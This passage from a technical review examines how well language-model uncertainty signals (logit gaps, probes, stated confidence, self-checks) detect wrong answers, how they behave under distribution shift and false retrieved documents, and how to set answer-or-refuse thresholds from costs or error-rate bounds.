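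Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. At each token they computed four measures of certainty from the 20 most probable next tokens, then averaged each measure over the whole response. One measure, the logit gap, is the difference in log-probability between the first and the twentieth token. Another, self-certainty, is the negative of the average log-probability of all 20, so it is high when the alternatives are very improbable.

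To measure how well certainty separates questions, they checked how often the question with the higher average certainty was the one the model got right more often. Chance is 0.5 in both columns:

| Measure | Right from wrong answers to the same question | Easier from harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
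| Log of the highest probability | 0.528 | 0.659 |

Every measure separated questions better than answers, for every model on every dataset. Part of the second column's advantage comes from averaging certainty over many responses, which removes some noise. But the difference was also large when Zhou and colleagues compared single responses. The logit gap correctly ranked 80% of pairs of responses to different questions and 58% of pairs of responses to the same question. Its pooled AUROC was 0.80.

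Some of the difference comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. These make it easier to separate questions, but they cannot be used in the comparison within questions. When Zhou and colleagues left them out, the logit gap's score for separating questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Its remaining lead over the logit gap's score within questions could have been due to chance, though the lead stayed clear for the last two measures.

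Information about whether an answer is right also appears late in the response. Near the beginning, the logit gap already separated easier from harder questions but was close to chance at separating right responses from wrong ones. For four of the five models, it separated right from wrong best when measured on the tokens of the final answer, where the average AUROC over all five models was 0.63.

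A score can also be well calibrated while measuring only the difficulty of the question, as Xia and colleagues' simulation showed. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, which tested nine models with 30 responses per question. Asking the model for a confidence of either 0 or 1 gave the best calibration after rescaling, with an expected calibration error of 0.005. But for a right and a wrong response to the same question, the right one had the higher score only 52.2% of the time. P(True) had a larger calibration error, 0.030, but it gave the right response the higher score 62.3% of the time. So a model can have some information about a particular answer that its best-calibrated score doesn't capture.

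### When knowing the difficulty is enough

Most systems give each user one answer to one question. Rejecting a wrong answer helps the user whether the classifier detected uncertainty or recognised a difficult subject. In the example of 500 easy and 500 hard questions, the difficulty classifier raises accuracy among the answers users see from 50% to 80%. The pooled AUROC is the right measure for this use, because the system compares answers to different questions. If a question-only baseline matches a more elaborate classifier, a developer may as well use the baseline, which takes less compute and can be run before the search begins.

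A score based only on difficulty has drawbacks, though. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that is weak in history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A classifier that has learned only that the model is weak in history will reject its correct answers about Lincoln along with its wrong answers about other people. It will also miss errors on easy questions, including those caused by a bad document, and users may be least likely to suspect these errors.

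Choosing among answers to the same question requires a score that differs between them. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) therefore scores the question and each response separately. It tests the response score on questions where a model gave both true and false responses. Choosing responses by this score reduced false answers for nearly all the models and datasets.

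### Trusting and choosing in GrowOVER

Ko and colleagues' classifier chooses a passage and then decides whether to trust the answer. The question's difficulty could explain good decisions about trust, but not good choices of passage.

The quality gap doesn't show whether the decision to trust an answer depends on the model's certainty or the question's difficulty. On the six original question sets, before any questions were removed or regrouped, Seo and colleagues' weakest question-only result was an AUROC of 0.67. If a classifier of that quality trusted 60% of GrowOVER's September answers, 43.5% of all the answers were correct, and the classifier's scores had bell-shaped distributions, the gap would be about 23 points. Ko and colleagues found a gap of 25.5 points. This estimate is rough, since Seo and colleagues used other questions, a newer model and no documents, but it suggests that a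 classifier that uses only the question could easily produce a gap of this size. The similar gaps for New, Changed and Unchanged questions don't rule this out, because each kind contains easy and hard questions.

The results for choosing are more informative. After a second search, the system keeps whichever answer the classifier rates as more reliable. These are the average scores over the four months for questions whose first answer it rejected:

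| Kind of question | First answer | Second answer | Answer the classifier chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 26.0 | 19.6 | 28.7 |
| Changed | 20.0 | 11.9 | 22.0 |
| Unchanged | 27.3 | 21.9 | 31.0 |

A question-only classifier would give both answers the same score. Its best strategy would be to always keep the first answer, which averages 27.3 on Unchanged questions. Ko and colleagues' classifier reached 31.0, so it must have used something besides the question.

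The classifier could be relying on the passage, since checking whether the passage seems to answer the question might be enough to choose which answers to trust. A suitable control would be a small text encoder that reads the question and the passage and is trained on the same labels as the classifier. If the encoder chose as well as the classifier and produced as large a gap, we would have no reason to think that the hidden state had added anything about the model's certainty.

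## When does the signal fail?

A classifier that has learned to recognise hard subjects or promising passages can keep working as long as new questions resemble its training data, but it tends to fail when the data change. It can also fail on familiar questions if a document misleads the language model or if the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

### New questions

Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama 2 7B's responses in RAGTruth. The probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on other RAGTruth responses, but only 0.51 on SQuAD. Four other detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, so none was much better than guessing.

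The loss was smaller than these figures suggest, because the probe's AUROC within each type of task had been at most 0.69. Training on a similar task didn't prevent the loss. A probe trained only on the question-answering part of RAGTruth also scored 0.51 on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset.

ReDeEP, the detector that measures how a model's layers use the source, has a few adjustable settings instead of thousands of trained weights, but it had the same problem. With Llama 3 8B, its AUROC on Dolly, another collection of responses, was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. The loss was much smaller on RAGTruth, where its AUROC was 0.75 with settings tuned on RAGTruth and 0.72 with settings tuned on Dolly. A method that needs no training may therefore still need labelled examples from the developer's own application.

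*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) makes a linear probe more flexible by adding a few trainable vectors to the language model's input, usually at the start. The model's weights stay fixed, but the vectors change the hidden states it computes from the text. Training adjusts the vectors together with the probe's linear layer to make errors easier to detect. This worked well on familiar data. For Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.762 for an ordinary linear probe.

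They then trained both kinds of probe on two sets of questions and tested them on a third, using Gemma 3 12B:

| Test set | Linear probe | Probe with trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Only the result of 0.63 is a clear improvement, and it is still low. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest that the datasets differ too much in answer format and types of error. TriviaQA answers are short phrases, MedQA answers are chosen from several options, and GSM8K answers are numbers reached through several steps of working.

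Probes lost less accuracy when applied to a new language model than when applied to new questions. A probe trained on one model's TriviaQA answers was usually somewhat less accurate on another model's answers, but it still worked. The best probe was typically one based on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, whichever model had written the answers.

The most encouraging results on new data come from Rathmayr and colleagues, whose probes read finished responses through a separate model. They trained the probes on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval, another collection of accurate and faulty responses. The ranges cover four different reading models:

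| Task | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.86–0.87 | 0.84–0.94 |
| Summarising | 0.77–0.84 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Dialogue | not in the collection | 0.68–0.80 |

These probes average the hidden states over the whole response, use a middle layer and restrict the size of the weights. Any of these choices might explain why they transferred better than Dubanowska and colleagues' probe, as might the newer models or the choice of test set. The results for summaries show that a probe may transfer poorly even between datasets for the same task. RAGTruth contains thousands of summaries, but the probes' scores still fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on HaluEval's summaries.

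The obvious fix is to retrain on labels from the new setting, and how well the labels match that setting matters more than how many there are. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on at least 100,000 answers to ordinary questions, given without documents and marked by word overlap. These probes scored 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth, whereas probes trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses with human labels scored 0.88 to 0.89. The two sets of probes also differed in technical details, but a closer comparison still showed a gap of 0.08 to 0.21.

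GrowOVER did not test its classifier on a change this large. The later tests used the same kind of question about the same encyclopedia, so the classifier's modest decline over the months is weak evidence of how well it would do on, for example, medical questions.

### When errors become rare

A probe that ranks responses well on new data can still make poor decisions if the share of faulty responses has changed. Rathmayr and colleagues measured their probes' decisions with F1, which combines the precision and recall of the flags. At a threshold of 0.5, their best probe had an F1 of 0.76 on RAGTruth as a whole, where 35% of responses were faulty. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, where about 10% were faulty, its F1 was 0.40.

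Most of that drop could come from the error rate alone. Suppose a detector flags 80% of faulty responses and 20% of sound ones:

| Faulty responses per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 280 | 130 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but most of its alarms are false when errors are rare. The probe also ranked answers slightly less well on the two GPT models, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82, compared with an average of 0.86 over all six models.

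A developer can correct the scores without retraining if only the error rate has changed. Let r be the old share of faulty responses and r′ the new one:

new odds = old odds × [r′ / (1 − r′)] / [r / (1 − r)]  (16)

If the error rate falls from 35% to 9%, a response that accurately scored 0.5 for probability of error should now score 0.16. This correction doesn't change how the responses are ranked. Ranking them better requires more labelled errors, which become harder to find as models improve. At GPT-4's error rate of 9.3%, someone would have to check about 1,075 responses to find 100 errors.

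### False documents

Rathmayr and colleagues' labels record only whether the documents support a response, so adding more such labels would not help when a document is wrong.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, measured how false documents affect a model's certainty. They took 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible but false versions of the supporting passages. Three open models then answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct one and 15 times with the false one. The researchers were most interested in questions that a model usually answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with the false one.

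Their measure of uncertainty uses the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For the K highest-scoring tokens:

uncertainty = K / sum of (score + 1)  (17)

High scores count as strong evidence, so they give low uncertainty. When answers turned from right to wrong, uncertainty stayed low or fell for all three models, most strongly for Gemma 3 12B. It should have risen if the models had detected a conflict between the passage and what they had learned. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which the researchers tested only on Natural Questions, had more stable uncertainty.

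Adding the same amount to every raw score changes the measured uncertainty but not the probabilities. With two tokens scored 20 and 18, the uncertainty is 2 / (21 + 19) = 0.05. With scores of 30 and 28 it is 0.03, although the more likely token has a probability of 0.88 in both cases. The measured uncertainty can therefore fall without the model becoming more certain of its choice of words. The instruction to answer only from the sources provided may also have contributed. A model that follows it can be justifiably certain about what the page contains.

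According to the paper's abstract, its probes capture these shifts, but the reported comparison of probes with other signals uses TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and mathematics questions, not the answers that false passages had caused. On TruthfulQA, for example, the best probe for Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for average token probability. These gains on ordinary errors don't show that a probe would catch an error caused by a false passage.

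### How should a document change uncertainty?

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out five requirements for how uncertainty should change when a system adds a document to the prompt:

| Answer after adding the document | Relation to the document | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The document supports it | fall |
| Unchanged | The document contradicts it | rise |
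| Changed | The document supports the new answer and contradicts the old | fall |
| Changed | The document supports the old answer and contradicts the new | rise |
| Unchanged | The document is unrelated | stay about the same |

The tested methods were based on token probabilities, semantic entropy and the similarity of repeated answers. None met all five requirements, and the methods violated three of them in most cases. A correction based on the requirements improved AUROC.

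But the requirements assume that the document is true. Suppose a model answers "John Ford" without a document and "Howard Hawks" with the altered Stagecoach page. The page supports the new answer and contradicts the old one, so according to the third row, uncertainty should fall. One version of the method checks the requirements without reference answers, by testing whether the document supports the response. Here, it would increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

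Irrelevant documents are less dangerous than false ones. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in retrieval-augmented generation, added ten random documents to the ten retrieved by the search. Accuracy and certainty both fell for most methods on questions about a code repository and on checking facts in dialogue. Neither changed much on a set of short programming questions, where Llama 3.1 8B already got 88% right without documents. A signal that falls along with accuracy is still informative, although the paper's abstract describes the link between accuracy and certainty as breaking under noise.

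However, the link is partly built into how Nguyen and colleagues measured uncertainty. They turned every task into multiple choice, kept all the options that passed a cut-off, and used the average number kept as the measure of uncertainty. They set the cut-off on labelled questions so that the options kept would include the right answer about 90% of the time. If a model becomes less accurate, it takes more options to reach 90%, even if its probabilities are as confident as before. The measure can therefore rise when a model makes confident errors, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

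Nguyen and colleagues also put the model's own confidence scores in the prompt, but swapped the highest score with a lower one. Accuracy fell and uncertainty rose for most methods, although the documents and answer options were the same. A certainty score can therefore cause errors if a system includes it in the prompt.

### Checking the documents separately

Another approach is to check the documents before deciding whether to trust the model. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of documents sufficient if it contains the information needed for a plausible and definite answer to the question. Google's commercial model Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the documents were sufficient in 93% of 115 human-labelled examples. With so few examples, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

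Rejecting answers only because the documents are insufficient is a poor rule, because leading models of the time still answered 35 to 62% of such cases correctly. When Joren and colleagues combined document sufficiency with the model's confidence, the share of correct answers among those given rose by 2 to 10%. Confidence can complement sufficiency because it is about the model rather than the documents.

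The altered Stagecoach page would pass the sufficiency check. Joren and colleagues deliberately let a document count as sufficient even if its answer is wrong, because a live system has no reference answer to compare it with. But if the search returned both the original page and the altered one, the two together should fail the check, because contradictory information counts as insufficient.

Whether retraining the classifier can help with false documents depends on what the language model learned in its own training. If the model learned that John Ford directed the film, the altered page conflicts with that, and the model's hidden states may contain a trace of the conflict. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu's classifier for health questions detected confident errors after a misleading document, but only when its training prompts had the same arrangement of documents. GrowOVER's classifier was not trained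 this way, because none of its "misleading" examples contains a passage with a planted error.

If the model never learned who directed a film, its hidden states don't distinguish a page altered to credit Hawks from an accurate page about a film he did direct. Retraining the probe can't fix this, so the system needs another signal, such as a second document or a record of which sources have made mistakes before.

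### What training does to certainty

A model's certainty also depends on how it was trained. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning promotes calibration and reinforcement learning damages it.

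Suppose the right answer to some type of question is "yes" 70% of the time, and the model can't tell which cases are which. Let p be the probability it gives to "yes". Supervised fine-tuning minimises

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)  (18)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. A reward of 1 for each right answer gives an average reward of

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p  (19)

which is highest at p = 1. The model is then completely certain and still right only 70% of the time. This is a property of the reward, so a different reward could avoid it. If a model stated p as its confidence and lost points according to the Brier score, its best choice would again be 0.7.

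To test the argument, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B further in three ways on the same seven tasks. For tasks with fixed options, such as yes-or-no questions, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. For open questions, they used a version of P(True) that divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The division matters for some models, and it raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA from 0.52 to 0.78.

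| Version of Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| With more reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| With training on preferred answers (DPO) | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly helped. The evidence against reinforcement learning is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract describes both GRPO and DPO as degrading confidence, but only DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered AUROC. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged and slightly reduced the calibration error. The released model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and the experiment has no earlier version to compare it with, so it can't measure any damage from that training.

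The size of the improvement may also depend on the choice of test. Xie and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on the same seven tasks it was trained on, with the same question about whether an answer was correct. They don't report results for a task outside the training data, where Mrykhin and Malykh's results give reason to expect a smaller improvement.

Fine-tuning can also damage the model's answers. Xie and colleagues found that training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, lowered accuracy on those problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. A developer who fine-tunes a model to repair its confidence should therefore test its accuracy again and refit any probe on its hidden states, because those will have changed too.

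### Stated confidence predicts what a model will do

When a provider exposes only text, a developer may have to rely on the confidence that the model states. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what this number measures. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose between showing it to a user and replying "I don't know". The model didn't know about this choice when it gave the rating. Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted the choice with how well it predicted correctness:

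gap = AUROC for the later choice − AUROC for correctness  (20)

The average gap was 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. For token probabilities, it was close to zero. The eight models included GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

Stated confidence can predict a model's choice to show an answer better than it predicts correctness, even if it contains only information about correctness. For example, if a model shows the answers it rates 6 or higher out of 10 and withholds the rest, its ratings predict that choice with an AUROC of 1, however well they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore took four models without reasoning and removed the part of their ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice in all eight combinations of model and question set, with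 a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, which is about chance.

This is good evidence that stated confidence partly measures how ready a model is to commit to an answer, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. The analysis assumes that token probabilities capture most of the available information about correctness. That is more plausible for these models than for reasoning models, because a reasoning model's uncertainty can be spread over many steps and the token probability is taken at only one point.

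Kumaran also found that a probe on Gemma 4 31B's hidden state just after an answer predicted whether the model would later stand by that answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe trained on correctness at the same position reached only about 0.66, no better than the ratings and token probabilities combined. A probe trained on whether the model stands by its answers could therefore score very well and still be a poor guide to which answers are right.

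Rescaling the ratings can't fix this. For the models without reasoning, token probabilities predicted correctness better than the ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. For reasoning models the choice is less clear, since the ratings did better in four of the seven combinations where both signals were available.

When the models without reasoning could decide whether to answer, they withheld wrong answers only 3 to 22 percentage points more often than right ones, so letting the model decide isn't a solution either. None of these experiments included the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

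### Asking the model to check its answer

A model can also check a particular answer, as in Kadavath and colleagues' P(True). Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared such a check with two signals that need no second prompt. Five small open models chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token, then judged whether that option was true or false. Phalod also tried the summed log-probability, which does not adjust for length. These are the AUROCs for three of the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions:

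| Model | Question set | Average log-probability | Summed log-probability | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | ARC-Challenge | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
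| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

For Qwen2.5 7B, the self-check was excellent on science questions but worse than the summed log-probability on questions about misconceptions. Phalod suggests that a model may detect an error in its reasoning more easily than a fluent falsehood, but warns that the two question sets also differ in other ways. The explanation is plausible because a model that has learned a misconception will use the same misconception to check its answer.

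The results for DeepSeek's model are weaker evidence about self-checking because it is a reasoning model, and the test scored fixed options without letting it reason. It got only 28% of the science questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The summed log-probability is not a perfectly matched baseline for the self-check, because the two methods sometimes select different options. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the log-probability had a lower AUROC than the self-check on science questions (0.693 compared with 0.759). But when the system answered 80% of the questions, the log-probability also had a lower error rate (33% compared with 39%), possibly just because it picked the right option more often.

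TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA means it tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. A classifier trained on labelled answers could learn to reverse the score, raising the AUROC to 0.637. The same reversal would lower the AUROC on the science questions to 0.475, because the original score was slightly better than chance there.

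## What is gained when the signal decides what happens next?

Once a classifier has rejected an answer, the system can refuse to answer, pass the question to a person or try again. The best threshold depends on the drawbacks of each option and on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose a company's help system answers questions from staff. A right answer costs nothing. A wrong one costs 10 minutes of someone's time to put right, and a refusal costs 3 minutes because a colleague has to answer instead. Let W be the cost of a wrong answer, R the cost of a refusal and p the probability that the answer is right. Showing the answer costs (1 − p) × W on average, and refusing costs R. Showing it is cheaper when (1 − p) × W is less than R, which rearranges to:

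trust the answer if p > 1 − R / W  (21)

The break-even probability here is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Showing an answer that has a 0.8 probability of being correct loses an average of 2 minutes, and showing one with a probability of 0.6 loses 4.

The rule only works if the probability is calibrated. If answers scored 0.8 are really right 60% of the time, the system will show them at an average cost of 4 minutes when refusing would have cost 3. A developer with labelled answers can avoid this problem by calculating the average cost at several thresholds and picking the cheapest. The earlier example of 1,000 answers, with four possible scores, gives these results:

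| Lowest score trusted | Wrong answers shown | Refusals | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 800 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 90 | 400 | 2.1 |
| 0.60 | 170 | 200 | 2.3 |
| 0.35 | 300 | 0 | 3.0 |

Refusing everything would also cost 3.0 minutes per question, so the classifier saves 0.9 minutes at its best threshold.

The calculation needs repeating whenever the prompt changes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that switching between equivalent ways of asking for confidence in the same answer could change the score enough to reverse a decision.

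The system can also try a second time. Suppose a new search takes half a minute and leads to answers that are right 65% of the time. Showing all of them would lose an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 10 = 4 minutes, so it would be better to refuse immediately and lose 3. But if the classifier can separate these answers into two equal groups, one right 90% of the time and the other 40%, the system can show the better group and refuse the rest. The average loss is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 minutes. Trying again now loses less time than refusing immediately, even though the new answers are still right only 65% of the time overall.

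A system that never refuses faces a simpler choice. If a second attempt costs k and produces a right answer with probability q, replacing the first answer pays off when:

q − p > k / W  (22)

In this example, the second answer has to be at least five percentage points more likely to be right.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, stated the payoffs in the prompt so that the language model could take them into account. In their main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. An answer is then worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than 0.4 when p is above 0.7. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as telling the truth. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, with the average payoff calculated from the other two columns:

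| Method | Coverage | Wrong among answers given | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 97% | 53% | −0.05 |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles in the prompt | 56% | 36% | 0.34 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 0.37 |
| Refusing everything | 0% | – | 0.40 |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 0.45 |

With the payoffs in its prompt, the model declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. It still answered too often under those payoffs, since refusing every question would have earned more. The simple instruction earned the most, although Zong and colleagues count its low coverage as a weakness. They used the payoffs to steer the model and don't present them as anyone's real payoffs, so the last column doesn't show which prompt is best. But a developer can't assume that a model will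 act on a break-even value just because the prompt implies one.

### How a gap of 25 points became a gain of 2.4

Ko and colleagues' system never refuses, so its classifier can help only by choosing a passage and by triggering a second search. They compared the full system with simpler ones on September's questions:

| System | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No documents | 17.4 |
| Three passages in one prompt | 42.5 |
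| The same, after further training on September's articles | 43.4 |
| One passage, chosen by the classifier | 43.5 |
| The same, with a second search after a rejection | 44.9 |

Most of the score comes from retrieval. The classifier's two uses added 2.4 points to the plain retrieval system's score, more than the 0.9 points from further training. With over 36,000 questions, the gain is too large to be due to chance.

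The first 1.0 point came from using one passage instead of three. The system had not yet rejected any answers, so the quality gap doesn't affect this step. Some of the improvement may come from the shorter prompt rather than the classifier, because one passage contains less to confuse the model. A run with only the search's top passage would have separated the two effects, but Ko and colleagues don't report one.

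The other 1.4 points came from the second search. The gain from trying again is:

gain = share of answers rejected × average improvement in those answers  (23)

The classifier rejected about 40% of the answers, so the rejected answers must have improved by about 3.5 points on average. This calculation leaves out the 25.5-point gap between trusted and rejected answers because a second attempt might not close it. If the second attempt had closed the gap, the overall gain would have been 10.2 points, the amount by which the trusted answers beat the overall average.

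The second attempts were worse than the first, falling from 26.0 to 19.6 on New questions, because the second search has to skip the three closest passages. Ko and colleagues report that this search had 14.6% accuracy in September, presumably the share of searches that found the evidence. If so, about six in seven second attempts lacked the evidence.

The system still gained because the classifier chose between the two answers, which raised the average for these questions to 28.7. Replacing every rejected answer with the second attempt would have lowered the overall average by about two points.

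The classifier also sets the draft answer's weight in the second search, but the weighting made little difference. The search's accuracy was 13.4% with the question alone, 14.5% with the draft always added in full and 14.6% with the classifier's weighting. The weighting was more useful for Changed questions, where an outdated draft can mislead the search. The four-month averages for those questions were 12.2%, 10.6% and 12.6%, in the same order. In dialogue, choosing a passage raised the September BLEU score from 4.44 to 4.68, and the second search added only 0.02.

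A large gap also doesn't mean the trusted answers are good enough to show. If we treat F1 as the share of correct answers, 54% of GrowOVER's trusted answers were right. With the help system's time penalties, showing one would lose 4.6 minutes on average, so refusing every question would lose less time.

### Searching only when the model is uncertain

A system can also use certainty to decide whether to search for documents, which is called adaptive retrieval. The model first answers without documents, and the system searches only if a certainty signal is low. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 standard certainty signals with eight more elaborate systems, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six sets. It counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer.

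The certainty signal in the table is the highest entropy at any token of the answer. The table also includes DRAGIN, an elaborate system that can search several times while the model writes. The hypothetical ideal system always correctly predicts whether a search will be needed. The questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA require facts from several articles.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Model calls on 2Wiki | Searches on 2Wiki |
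|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 63.6% | 31.8% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search | 49.6% | 61.0% | 37.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Search if entropy is high | 50.6% | 65.0% | 37.6% | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% | 66.6% | 45.6% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Ideal | 60.8% | 73.6% | 50.0% | 1.7 | 0.68 |

Certainty was most useful on TriviaQA, where searching for every question made the answers slightly worse. The entropy rule searched for only 22% of the questions and was four points more accurate than always searching. On Natural Questions, it gained one point, while an ideal rule would have gained 11. With 500 questions, that one-point gain could be due to chance.

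DRAGIN clearly outperformed the entropy rule on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The entropy rule searched for 95% of these questions, so its decisions about when to search can't have caused the gap. A single search is often not enough when the second fact depends on the first.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the certainty signals as far more efficient, which is true compared with the elaborate systems, one of which made more than 50 model calls per question. But always searching takes only one call, while adaptive retrieval takes two whenever it decides to search. The published counts also seem to omit the extra samples that some signals require. For example, a signal based on the similarity of several sampled answers is listed at 1.6 calls on Natural Questions, which covers only the first answer and a second one for the 58% of questions that triggered a search.

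A more basic limitation is that a certainty signal estimates p, the chance that the current answer is right, whereas the benefit of searching depends on q − p, where q is the chance that the answer is right after a search. On MuSiQue, a set of hard questions that require several facts, the model was right 10.6% of the time without documents and 10.0% with them. The certainty signals correctly detected that the model didn't know the answers and triggered a search for nearly every question, but the searches didn't help.

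The researchers also tested 1,659 real questions from users of a commercial system, with answers rated for usefulness from 0 to 1. Always searching scored 0.736 and never searching scored 0.442. The ideal rule reached 0.743, so on these questions a signal could save searches but hardly improve the answers over always searching. A rule based on average token entropy triggered a search for 42% of the questions and scored 0.601. Searching for the same number of randomly chosen questions would have scored about 0.57, so the signal contributed little.

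(Certainty can also ration other computation. Xie and colleagues used it to save retrieval, and the authors of *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* used it to set how many answers to sample.)

### A threshold with a bound on the error rate

Sometimes a developer has no costs to work from but has promised an error rate, such as no more than 10% wrong among trusted answers. The obvious method, which Phillips and colleagues used, is to choose the lowest threshold that meets the target on a set of labelled answers. This usually fails because it tends to pick thresholds that met the target on those answers by luck. Lin and Dong (2026) tested the method in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, using two models and two question sets and splitting the data at random 100 times. With a target of 15%, the error rate on the test questions exceeded the target in 61 to 72 of the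 100 splits.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add a safety margin. They set aside labelled answers for calibration, separate from the data used for testing. For each possible threshold, they count the trusted answers and the errors among them, then calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. They choose the threshold that trusts the most answers while keeping the bound within the target. The simpler of their two bounds comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

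upper bound = observed error rate + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)  (24)

Here n is the number of trusted answers in the calibration data, and δ is the accepted risk that the true error rate is above the bound. Suppose 20 of 200 trusted answers are wrong and δ is 0.05. The observed error rate is 10%, the margin is 8.7 points and the bound is 18.7%. With 100 errors in 1,000 trusted answers, the bound falls to 13.9%. The other bound, Clopper-Pearson, uses the exact distribution of the number of errors and gives about 14% for the sample of 200.

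These results use the Clopper–Pearson bound on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5 7B got 21% of all the questions wrong, and Vicuna 7B, an older model, got 41% wrong. The error rates are averages over the divisions of the data in which some threshold met the target.

| Target | Qwen: error | Qwen: coverage | Vicuna: error | Vicuna: divisions with no valid threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
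| 5% | 4.3% | 57% | – | 100 of 100 |
| 10% | 9.2% | 77% | 8.0% | 66 of 100 |
| 15% | 14.2% | 88% | 11.3% | 7 of 100 |
| 20% | 19.2% | 97% | 17.8% | 0 of 100 |

When no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable. For Vicuna at 5%, no group of answers selected by the certainty signal was both large enough and accurate enough to meet the target.

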